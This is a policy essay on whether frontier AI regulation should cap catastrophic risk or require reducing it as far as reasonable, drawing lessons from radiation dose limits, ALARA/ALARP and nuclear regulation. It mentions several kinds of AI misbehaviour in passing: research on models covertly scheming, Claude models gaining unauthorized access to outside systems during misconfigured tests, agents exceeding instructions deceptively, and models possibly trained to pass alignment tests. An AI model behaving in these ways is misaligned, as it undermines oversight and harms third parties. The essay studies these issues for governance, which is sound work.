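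Suppose 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon, and a model's help would raise each group's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. The model then adds about a 0.4% chance of an attack each year. If safeguards keep 19 out of 20 groups from getting that help, the added risk falls to 0.02%. But if the number of groups grows to 200, it rises to 0.2%. Under a risk threshold of 0.1%, the company could release the model with safeguards when there are 20 groups but not when there are 200. A capability threshold would treat the two cases alike, because the model is the same.

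The example also shows why companies mostly use capability thresholds. A company can test whether its model gives useful instructions, but it doesn't know how many groups are trying or how skilled they are. Governments may have intelligence about the groups but know less about the model. Past incidents provide little data, so estimates depend on modeling and expert judgment. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose low figures, and halving each of three uncertain inputs cuts the estimate to an eighth.

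As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Without the first step, nobody can tell how much risk a capability threshold allows. In 2024 companies seemed to skip that step. They mostly considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, rather than how likely that was.

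The EU AI Act also uses a third measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The Act classifies a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. This threshold determines which models get closer scrutiny, not whether a company may release them.

### The European rules

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler et al.). This requirement is a ceiling on risk, although the article doesn't put a number on it.

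The same article requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Like ICRP's old phrase "as low as practicable", this standard depends on what engineering allows, not on whether a reduction is worth its cost. Read strictly, it is a tougher duty than ALARA. But a company could argue that a risk already judged acceptable needs no further reduction, and the wording doesn't clearly settle the point.

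Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to assess and mitigate those risks. The Act calls for measures "proportionate to the risks", which leaves open when a company has done enough. A code of practice fills in the details, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Under the code, a company compares its risks with acceptance criteria, adds safeguards if a risk is too high, and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company adds more safeguards, holds the model back or withdraws it. It must also explain in a report why it decided to release the model.

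The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss a model's full abilities, users who get around the safeguards, and improvements to the model after the assessment. It serves the same purpose as the welding manager's plan for 2 rem per worker in case a bolt seized. A wider margin lowers the expected risk, but a company can stop reducing risk once it has the required margin. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies in other safety-critical industries often have to show before release that they could not reasonably reduce the risk further.

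Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission has given companies a reason to sign. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and has told them they can count on "increased trust".

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks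 that can inform later policies.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York also require system cards, which report on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. These additions would tell the public more about the risk, but they would not set a maximum or require companies to reduce it.

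SB 53 may still make a company's own ceiling enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Spanish radiography firms were in a similar position with the dose constraints in their operating manuals. A company that promises never to release a model above a stated risk could be fined for breaking that promise, while one that promises only to "consider" safeguards has little to violate. The law could therefore discourage companies from writing the precise ceilings that would be easiest to enforce.

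### What the companies promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Stelling and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI assessed the 12 frameworks that followed.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, tied levels of capability to required safeguards. At one level, for example, safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people could consistently use a model to get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic could not meet a required standard, it would pause training more capable models.

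OpenAI used two levels, High and Critical, and committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level if its safeguards were not good enough. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" and recommended a security level for each. Some of these covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind called the misalignment levels exploratory and gave them no acceptance criteria.

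All three frameworks let the company go ahead once it judged its safeguards adequate. After that, it mainly had to keep testing whether its models had reached the next level. The commitments that Stelling and colleagues describe did not require anyone to look for cheap ways to reduce the risk further. In the shielding example, a manager with only this kind of rule could leave her workers at 0.5 rem each and skip layer A, although it costs only $2,000 per person-rem.

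Some of these ceilings could also rise, because Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic said it might lower the safeguards it required if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own addition to the risk "would be small". A nuclear plant can't justify giving its workers 6 rem by pointing to another plant that does. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors or earlier models can let the total risk climb unnoticed, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

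Companies also tend to judge each type of risk separately. Suppose five companies each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic cyberattack, and another 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack. Every company is within its own ceilings, but together they allow a risk of about 1 in 100 a year. A dose limit avoids part of this problem because it covers a welder's total dose from every plant where she works. For rocket launches, American regulators replaced separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

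### How the frameworks scored on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the subject, 50% meant it covered the subject with important gaps, and 100% meant it met the highest standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

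The companies did especially badly at defining the maximum risk they would accept:

| Company | Score for setting a risk tolerance | What it defined |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks |
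| The other nine | Below 10% | Mostly general terms, such as Google DeepMind's "heightened risk of severe harm" |

No company combined severity with probability in its risk tolerance. xAI, for instance, gave a number of deaths but not what probability of those deaths it would accept. This is like a radiation rule that is meant to prevent cancer but sets no dose limit. No company documented how it chose its tolerance, and almost none described seeking outside guidance.

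The scores are based on what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Other scorers might well have chosen different percentages. But anyone can check whether a framework states a probability, so the finding that none does is more reliable than the rankings.

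The benchmark itself centers on a ceiling. It grades companies on whether they state the most risk they will accept and show that their safeguards keep the risk below that level. A company could earn full marks for its risk tolerance without promising to reduce any risk further.

### Proposals to bring in ALARP

Koessler and colleagues described in 2024 how AI rules could combine a ceiling with a duty to reduce risk, an option they drew from other industries but did not recommend. The scheme has two thresholds. Risk above the higher one is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

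The cost of safeguards would then not affect the ceiling, but it would determine how much a company had to do below it. Koessler and colleagues also report the usual complaints that ALARP is vague, makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. The NRC makes much the same complaints about ALARA.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a more direct case for ALARP. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers usually measure risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of human extinction looks infinite, so even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk, and no system could pass. Feakins and colleagues argue that ALARP eases this problem because a developer could release a system once the cost of reducing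 the risk further became grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

This only works if the harm has a finite value. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, and no cost is disproportionate. Even with a finite value, the required spending could be large. At $9 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $72 quadrillion, so a safeguard that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth $72 billion, and one that lowered it by one in a billion would be worth $72 million. Nobody can currently measure a safeguard's effect that precisely, so the result would depend on whose estimate the regulator accepted.

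Feakins and colleagues also want developers to build the safety case from a system's first design decisions through to its retirement. A "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. As an example, they cite a training method tested by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The method reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the rest as residual risk, but under ALARP it would first have to explain why another safeguard was not worth the cost.

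Ziosi and colleagues identify the same gap between AI and older industries but deliberately propose no solution. They list ALARP among the established ways to decide what risk is acceptable, and say that how AI companies could tie their own criteria to actual harms is an open problem. They also warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, especially when many of the harms are hard to quantify. This is also a problem for ALARP, which requires comparing costs with benefits to decide whether a cost is disproportionate.

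### Amodei's outline for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for laws on the most capable AI models. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which would have to follow such laws. The table draws on Stanton's account in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

| Principle | What it would require | Kind of rule |
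|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risk each time they start training a new model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Neither a ceiling nor a duty to reduce |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed organizations test models, and the government can block training or release | Ceiling on risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices | Neither |
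| Speed limit | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Limit on one use of AI |
| Pacing | The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Limit on the rate of progress |

The power to block models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" would be a stronger ceiling than those in the European code or the companies' frameworks, because the government would decide what risk is acceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but officials would also need a standard for what counts as unacceptable.

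Like the ICRP's 1928 restriction on working hours, the speed limit controls time, which is much easier to measure than risk. But a waiting period doesn't by itself require a company to spend the time making its model safer.

None of the five principles would make a company keep reducing a risk the government had found acceptable, even though Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Anthropic has taken one voluntary step that looks more like optimization. It postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let someone else run the model. Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay.

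Anthropic has also adopted a version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that domestic rules alone could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful systems first.

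## Whether an AI risk ceiling would matter less than a duty to reduce

Managers at nuclear plants can optimize radiation doses because they can measure a dose, put a price on avoiding it and learn within weeks whether a plan worked. AI developers can do only parts of this. How much a duty to reduce risk could add to a ceiling depends largely on which parts they can't do.

### Six conditions for optimization

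| Condition | Radiation at work | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Dose, read from a badge | None for the risk of catastrophe |
| An agreed link from exposure to harm | About 5% added risk of fatal cancer per sievert, disputed at low doses | None |
| Many cheap reductions | Yes | Yes for ordinary failures, unclear for the worst ones |
| An agreed price | $5,200 per person-rem at the NRC | A value per life, but no estimate of lives saved per safeguard |
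| Repeated feedback | From every job | From tests and incidents, not from catastrophes |
| Staff whose job is reduction | Health physicists | Safety teams and a few outside evaluators |

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

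This is more serious than ordinary measurement error. A badge left in a locker gives a low reading wherever its owner has been. Similarly, we learn little from a method that might rate the risk as low whether or not it is. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper investigation could change their assessment in either direction.

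Anthropic mostly states its conclusions in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, broad and undetected misalignment in a model as "very unlikely", and staff as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did exist. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The chance that such misalignment exists and staff fail to prevent a catastrophe is then 0.2% for the first reader and 5% for the second, a 25-fold difference. By contrast, a nuclear manager can usually assume that a single badge reading is accurate to within about 30%.

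For AI, the link from exposure to harm is also missing. The NRC's 90% confidence interval for cancer deaths per person-rem of radiation spans a factor of less than four. Koessler and colleagues suggest that risk models, which trace the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm, could fill the gap. For now, companies watch for capabilities that might come before a catastrophe, and even those are hard to judge.

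One such capability is automated research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators had extensive access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

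Some reductions in AI risk take little effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four tests, and checking the connection beforehand would have taken very little work.

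It is less clear that fixes like this reduce the chance of a catastrophe. If the main danger is a model that hides its goals, correcting visible mistakes may not affect it. The most useful reductions may also come early in development, as with low-cobalt steel in reactors. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on testing a finished system before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it doesn't crash in tests.

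Putting a price on a life is a smaller obstacle, because American agencies already value a statistical life at about $9 million and a regulator could use that figure for AI. But the regulator lacks an estimate of how many lives a safeguard would save. It would also have to decide whether to count the benefits people lose while a company delays a model, a question that rarely comes up for a radiation shield around a pipe.

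Feedback on AI risk is slower and less complete than at a nuclear plant, where a dosimeter can sound an alarm during the job. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic's July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the search left out some tests that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

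Incident data can still be useful. METR (2026) has charted incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. If companies collected such data consistently, they could compare themselves with one another, as nuclear plants do. But even if developers eliminated most of these incidents, they might not know how the probability of a catastrophe had changed.

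AI companies also have people whose job is to reduce risk, and they have begun to allow outside reviews. But the reviewers are in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors. Anthropic had the power to veto publication of METR's October review, though it made no redactions. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up their work. The NRC, by contrast, publishes every American reactor's collective dose each year.

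A duty to reduce risk can begin before all six conditions are met. In 1954, ICRP advised reducing doses to the lowest possible level, more than twenty years before it quantified the risk of cancer. But employers could already measure dose, so they could tell whether it was falling. For AI catastrophes, the lack of a comparable measurement is the biggest obstacle to such a duty.

### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

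Invented figures can illustrate how much a duty to reduce risk could require. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people and a regulator values each life at $10 million. Avoiding the catastrophe for certain would then be worth $100 trillion, and a safeguard that cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe, p, by 90% would be worth 0.9 × p × $100 trillion a year.

| Yearly probability without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Value of the safeguard per year |
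|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $9 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | $900 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | $9 million |

A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year would allow a developer whose risk is 1 in 10,000 to leave the safeguard out. A duty based on costs and benefits would require the same developer to add it if it cost $9 billion a year or less. With both rules in place, the ceiling would have a shadow price of zero, and the duty would determine how much protection the public got.

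But suppose the safeguard costs $500 million a year, and experts' estimates of the starting probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The safeguard is worth 18 times its cost on the most pessimistic estimate, but it costs more than 55 times its value on the most optimistic one. A test of gross disproportion wouldn't resolve this, because even if it required the developer to spend up to ten times the safeguard's value, the developer could still refuse on the most optimistic estimate.

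A regulator could average the estimates, but the result depends on the weights, and nobody has the data to show which weights are right. If the regulator gave the two extremes equal weight, the safeguard would be worth about $4.5 billion a year and the developer would have to buy it. If the regulator gave the pessimistic estimate a weight of only 1%, the safeguard would be worth about $99 million and the developer could refuse.

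The duty would still be clear for cheap measures. A safeguard that was just as effective but cost $1 million a year would be worth buying at every estimate in the table. Uncertainty makes the duty vague mainly for expensive measures, which for AI would include long delays.

### Why the duty might matter more

A company that only has to meet a ceiling has no legal reason to reduce risk below it. Risk may still fall well below the ceiling for other reasons. Doses at American reactors fell to a few percent of the limit partly because owners wanted shorter outages, and the steepest fall came before the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) became binding.

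AI developers have similar reasons to prevent ordinary failures, because customers notice when an agent deletes their files. But customers wouldn't notice if the yearly probability of a catastrophe fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. For the worst risks, developers may therefore be less like reactor owners than like radiography firms, which gain little commercially from lower doses. The comparison also suggests that a duty to reduce risk can achieve less than hoped. ALARA has applied to American radiographers since 1994, and their average dose in 2024 was still about nine times that of Department of Energy workers.

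Compliance with a risk ceiling is also very hard to verify. If catastrophes occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability per developer is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 6,000 years for five developers. A regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers that evidence too thin and writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

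An inspector could more easily check whether a developer had listed ways to reduce risk, estimated their costs and adopted the cheap ones. The NRC already judges ALARA this way. But a company can make a show of effort, which engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues describe this as safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the company had already decided.

Ceilings for AI can also go out of date quickly. The American radiation limit for workers has stood at about 5 rem a year since the 1950s. Anthropic, by contrast, reports updating its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. A duty to do whatever is reasonable to reduce risk can keep the same wording while the models and safeguards change.

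This objection applies mainly to ceilings on capability. A maximum probability of catastrophe would mean the same thing for any model, and Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that they avoid locking in safety measures too early. A risk threshold would therefore last longer, but nobody can yet measure whether a company meets it.

### Why the ceiling might matter more

Competition can weaken a duty that depends on what is reasonable. Suppose a safeguard worth $5 billion would delay a model by a month. The delay would cost each developer $2 billion if all of them had to wait, but it would cost a developer that waited alone $10 billion, because it would lose customers to the others. A developer acting alone could therefore call the safeguard unreasonable, even though it would be well worth the cost if everyone adopted it.

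A regulator could correct for this by ignoring business lost to competitors, which is mostly a gain for someone else. But the British test in *Edwards* weighs the risk against the owner's own sacrifice, so the law would have to exclude such losses explicitly. A ceiling avoids this problem because its level doesn't depend on what compliance costs.

Competition can also weaken voluntary ceilings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objected that the latest version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic has much more influence on the industry's safety practices when it is at the frontier.

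Companies sometimes accept delays. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. She thinks they should do more of this, but she also thinks lasting safety will probably require shared standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

A duty to reduce risk also leaves much to the judgment of the company that wants to proceed. Suppose ten developers consider the same risky training method, and their estimates of the yearly risk range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The developer with the lowest estimate would spend the least on safeguards and probably start first, although everyone would bear the risk. The lowest estimate is also the most likely to be too low. A regulator could instead apply one ceiling and one estimation method to all ten.

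Fear of having to pay compensation wouldn't solve this problem. A company worth $1 trillion could cover at most 1% of the $100 trillion loss in the illustration. A nuclear plant's owner can't pay for every conceivable accident either, but the welder who receives an extra dose is someone the plant employs and has to replace.

The case for a ceiling is strongest when no affordable safeguard reduces the risk enough. Suppose a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100, and the best affordable safeguards halve it to 1 in 200. The expected loss is still $500 billion a year. Halving the risk again would reduce that loss by $250 billion in one year, but suppose the only way to do so is to stop for several years, at a cost of $3 trillion. If only the one-year benefit counts, a tenfold disproportion test would require the developer to spend no more than $2.5 trillion, so it could refuse to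 stop.

 

The ICRP's principle of justification requires an activity to do more good than harm, so in theory it could stop the developer. But if the government believed that AI was worth $1 trillion a year, the activity would pass that test. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would rule out the activity whatever its benefits.

The October review gives reason to take this possibility seriously. If today's risk is low mainly because models aren't yet very capable, that protection will weaken as they become more capable. Safeguards might improve as quickly, but if they don't, a developer could comply fully with a duty to do what is reasonable while the risk kept rising.

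### Reactor accidents as a closer comparison

A reactor accident resembles an AI catastrophe more than a routine radiation dose does, because it is rare, could harm people far from the site, and has a probability that engineers must estimate from models. Reactor engineers have better data than people estimating AI risk, because plants test their pumps, valves and backup generators thousands of times. Even so, their estimates are hard to check. Five commercial reactors have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, higher than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for core damage. The world average includes old designs, so it doesn't prove that the estimates for American reactors are wrong.

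Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies its pairs of numbers to accidents as well as routine doses:

| What the target covers | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Routine dose to a radiation worker | 20 mSv a year (the legal limit) | 1 mSv a year |
| Risk that accidents at a site kill a given person living nearby | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
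| Risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The accident figures come from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), and the doses from separate ONR guidance, under which operators should also reduce routine doses as far as is reasonably practicable. For accidents, the two levels differ by a factor of 100, and between them risk is limited mainly by the duty to reduce it.

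The AI catastrophe in the illustration would kill 100,000 times as many people as an accident with 100 deaths. If the tolerable probability fell in the same proportion, the ceiling would be 1 in 10 billion a year. Nobody could show that an AI developer met that ceiling, but if one did, the expected loss would be only $10,000 a year, and a duty based on costs and benefits would require almost nothing more. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, and the duty could require a great deal. Whether the duty matters more than the ceiling therefore depends heavily on how strict the ceiling is.

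By the same arithmetic, a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of 100 deaths is also an expected loss of $10,000 a year at $10 million per life. Larger accidents, evacuations and contaminated land increase the figure, but cost-benefit analysis alone would often justify little spending. Yet Britain's duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) does seem to affect its plants. The UK government expects a more proportionate approach to ALARP to reduce costs and delays, which would make no sense if operators were only working to meet the ceiling.

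A likely explanation is that operators mostly show compliance by following established good practice and use calculations as a supplement. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* puts cost-benefit analysis in an appendix. AI developers have much less established practice to follow, so a British-style duty would start out weaker for AI and grow stronger as the industry agreed on standards.

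In the United States, by contrast, the NRC adopted safety goals in 1986 under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. For cancer, that is about 2 in a million a year. The goals are not legal limits. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

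The NRC's backfit rule normally requires it to show that an upgrade at an existing plant would substantially increase safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. This test doesn't apply when the upgrade is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. Adequate protection works like a ceiling without a number, because the NRC must require it whatever it costs.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC used both routes. In 2012 it ordered American reactors to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment to keep fuel cool if an extreme event disabled the permanent systems. It treated the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't need to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. NRC staff also recommended filters that would catch radioactive material if operators had to vent steam from certain boiling-water reactors. The estimated benefits exceeded the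 cost only if the staff also counted factors they couldn't express in dollars. The commissioners required stronger vents but not the filters, and in 2015 they decided against a further rule.

In this American case, the ceiling produced the major change and the cost test helped block another. In Britain, the duty appears to have more effect, probably in large part because of who bears the burden of proof. A British operator has to show that further protection isn't reasonably practicable, while the NRC has to show that an upgrade is worth its cost. Under the American arrangement, an AI regulator would usually lose, because it would have to prove the value of a $500 million safeguard with estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

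### Combining the two rules

The British nuclear model, which combines a ceiling with a duty to reduce risk below it, could apply directly to AI. Britain already uses a version of it for rocket launches. Under UK government guidance, the spaceflight regulator accepts a tolerable risk only if the applicant clearly demonstrates that reducing it further isn't reasonably practicable. The regulator also compares the applicant's numerical estimates with the risk framework and considers the risk to society as well as to individuals.

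Regulators can make such a duty stricter as risk approaches the ceiling. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that costs should exceed benefits by a factor of 2 before an operator could refuse to reduce a low risk to the public, and by a factor of 10 for a high one. If the starting probability is 1 in 1 million, the $500 million safeguard is worth $90 million, so the developer could refuse it at a factor of 2 but would have to buy it at a factor of 10. The weakness of this design is that both the ceiling and the factor depend on a probability that the developer will usually estimate itself, and a low estimate saves it money.

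Another design would avoid probabilities by combining a ceiling on capability with a list of required safeguards. Any model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon, for instance, would need specified security and monitoring, and the regulator would ban capabilities for which no safeguard was good enough. Inspectors could check most of this. But companies would have little reason to go beyond the list, and the regulator would have to keep revising it, because a list written for chatbots might not cover the main dangers of AI systems that do research.

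Something like diagnostic reference levels could keep the duty active without a list. Developers would report measures such as the share of internal AI activity they monitor, or how often their models go beyond their instructions in standard tests. Any company that did much worse than the others would have to find out why and explain it, and a separate ceiling would apply to all of them. The comparison would require far more openness than exists now. Cotra observes that developers learn about one another's methods mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they could also all be equally lax, and the comparison would not reveal it. And a company might train its models to score well on the tests without making them safer.

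A regulator could also make uncertainty count against the developer, by requiring even a pessimistic estimate of the risk to fall below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 100,000 and credible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The developer couldn't proceed until it had added safeguards or found evidence that ruled out the higher estimates. This would reward companies for producing the evidence that METR found lacking. Below the ceiling, the developer would still have to adopt any safeguard clearly worth its cost. But someone would have to decide which pessimistic estimates were credible. If the regulator accepted all of them, no advanced model could pass, and if it let companies dismiss the inconvenient ones, the ceiling would have little effect.
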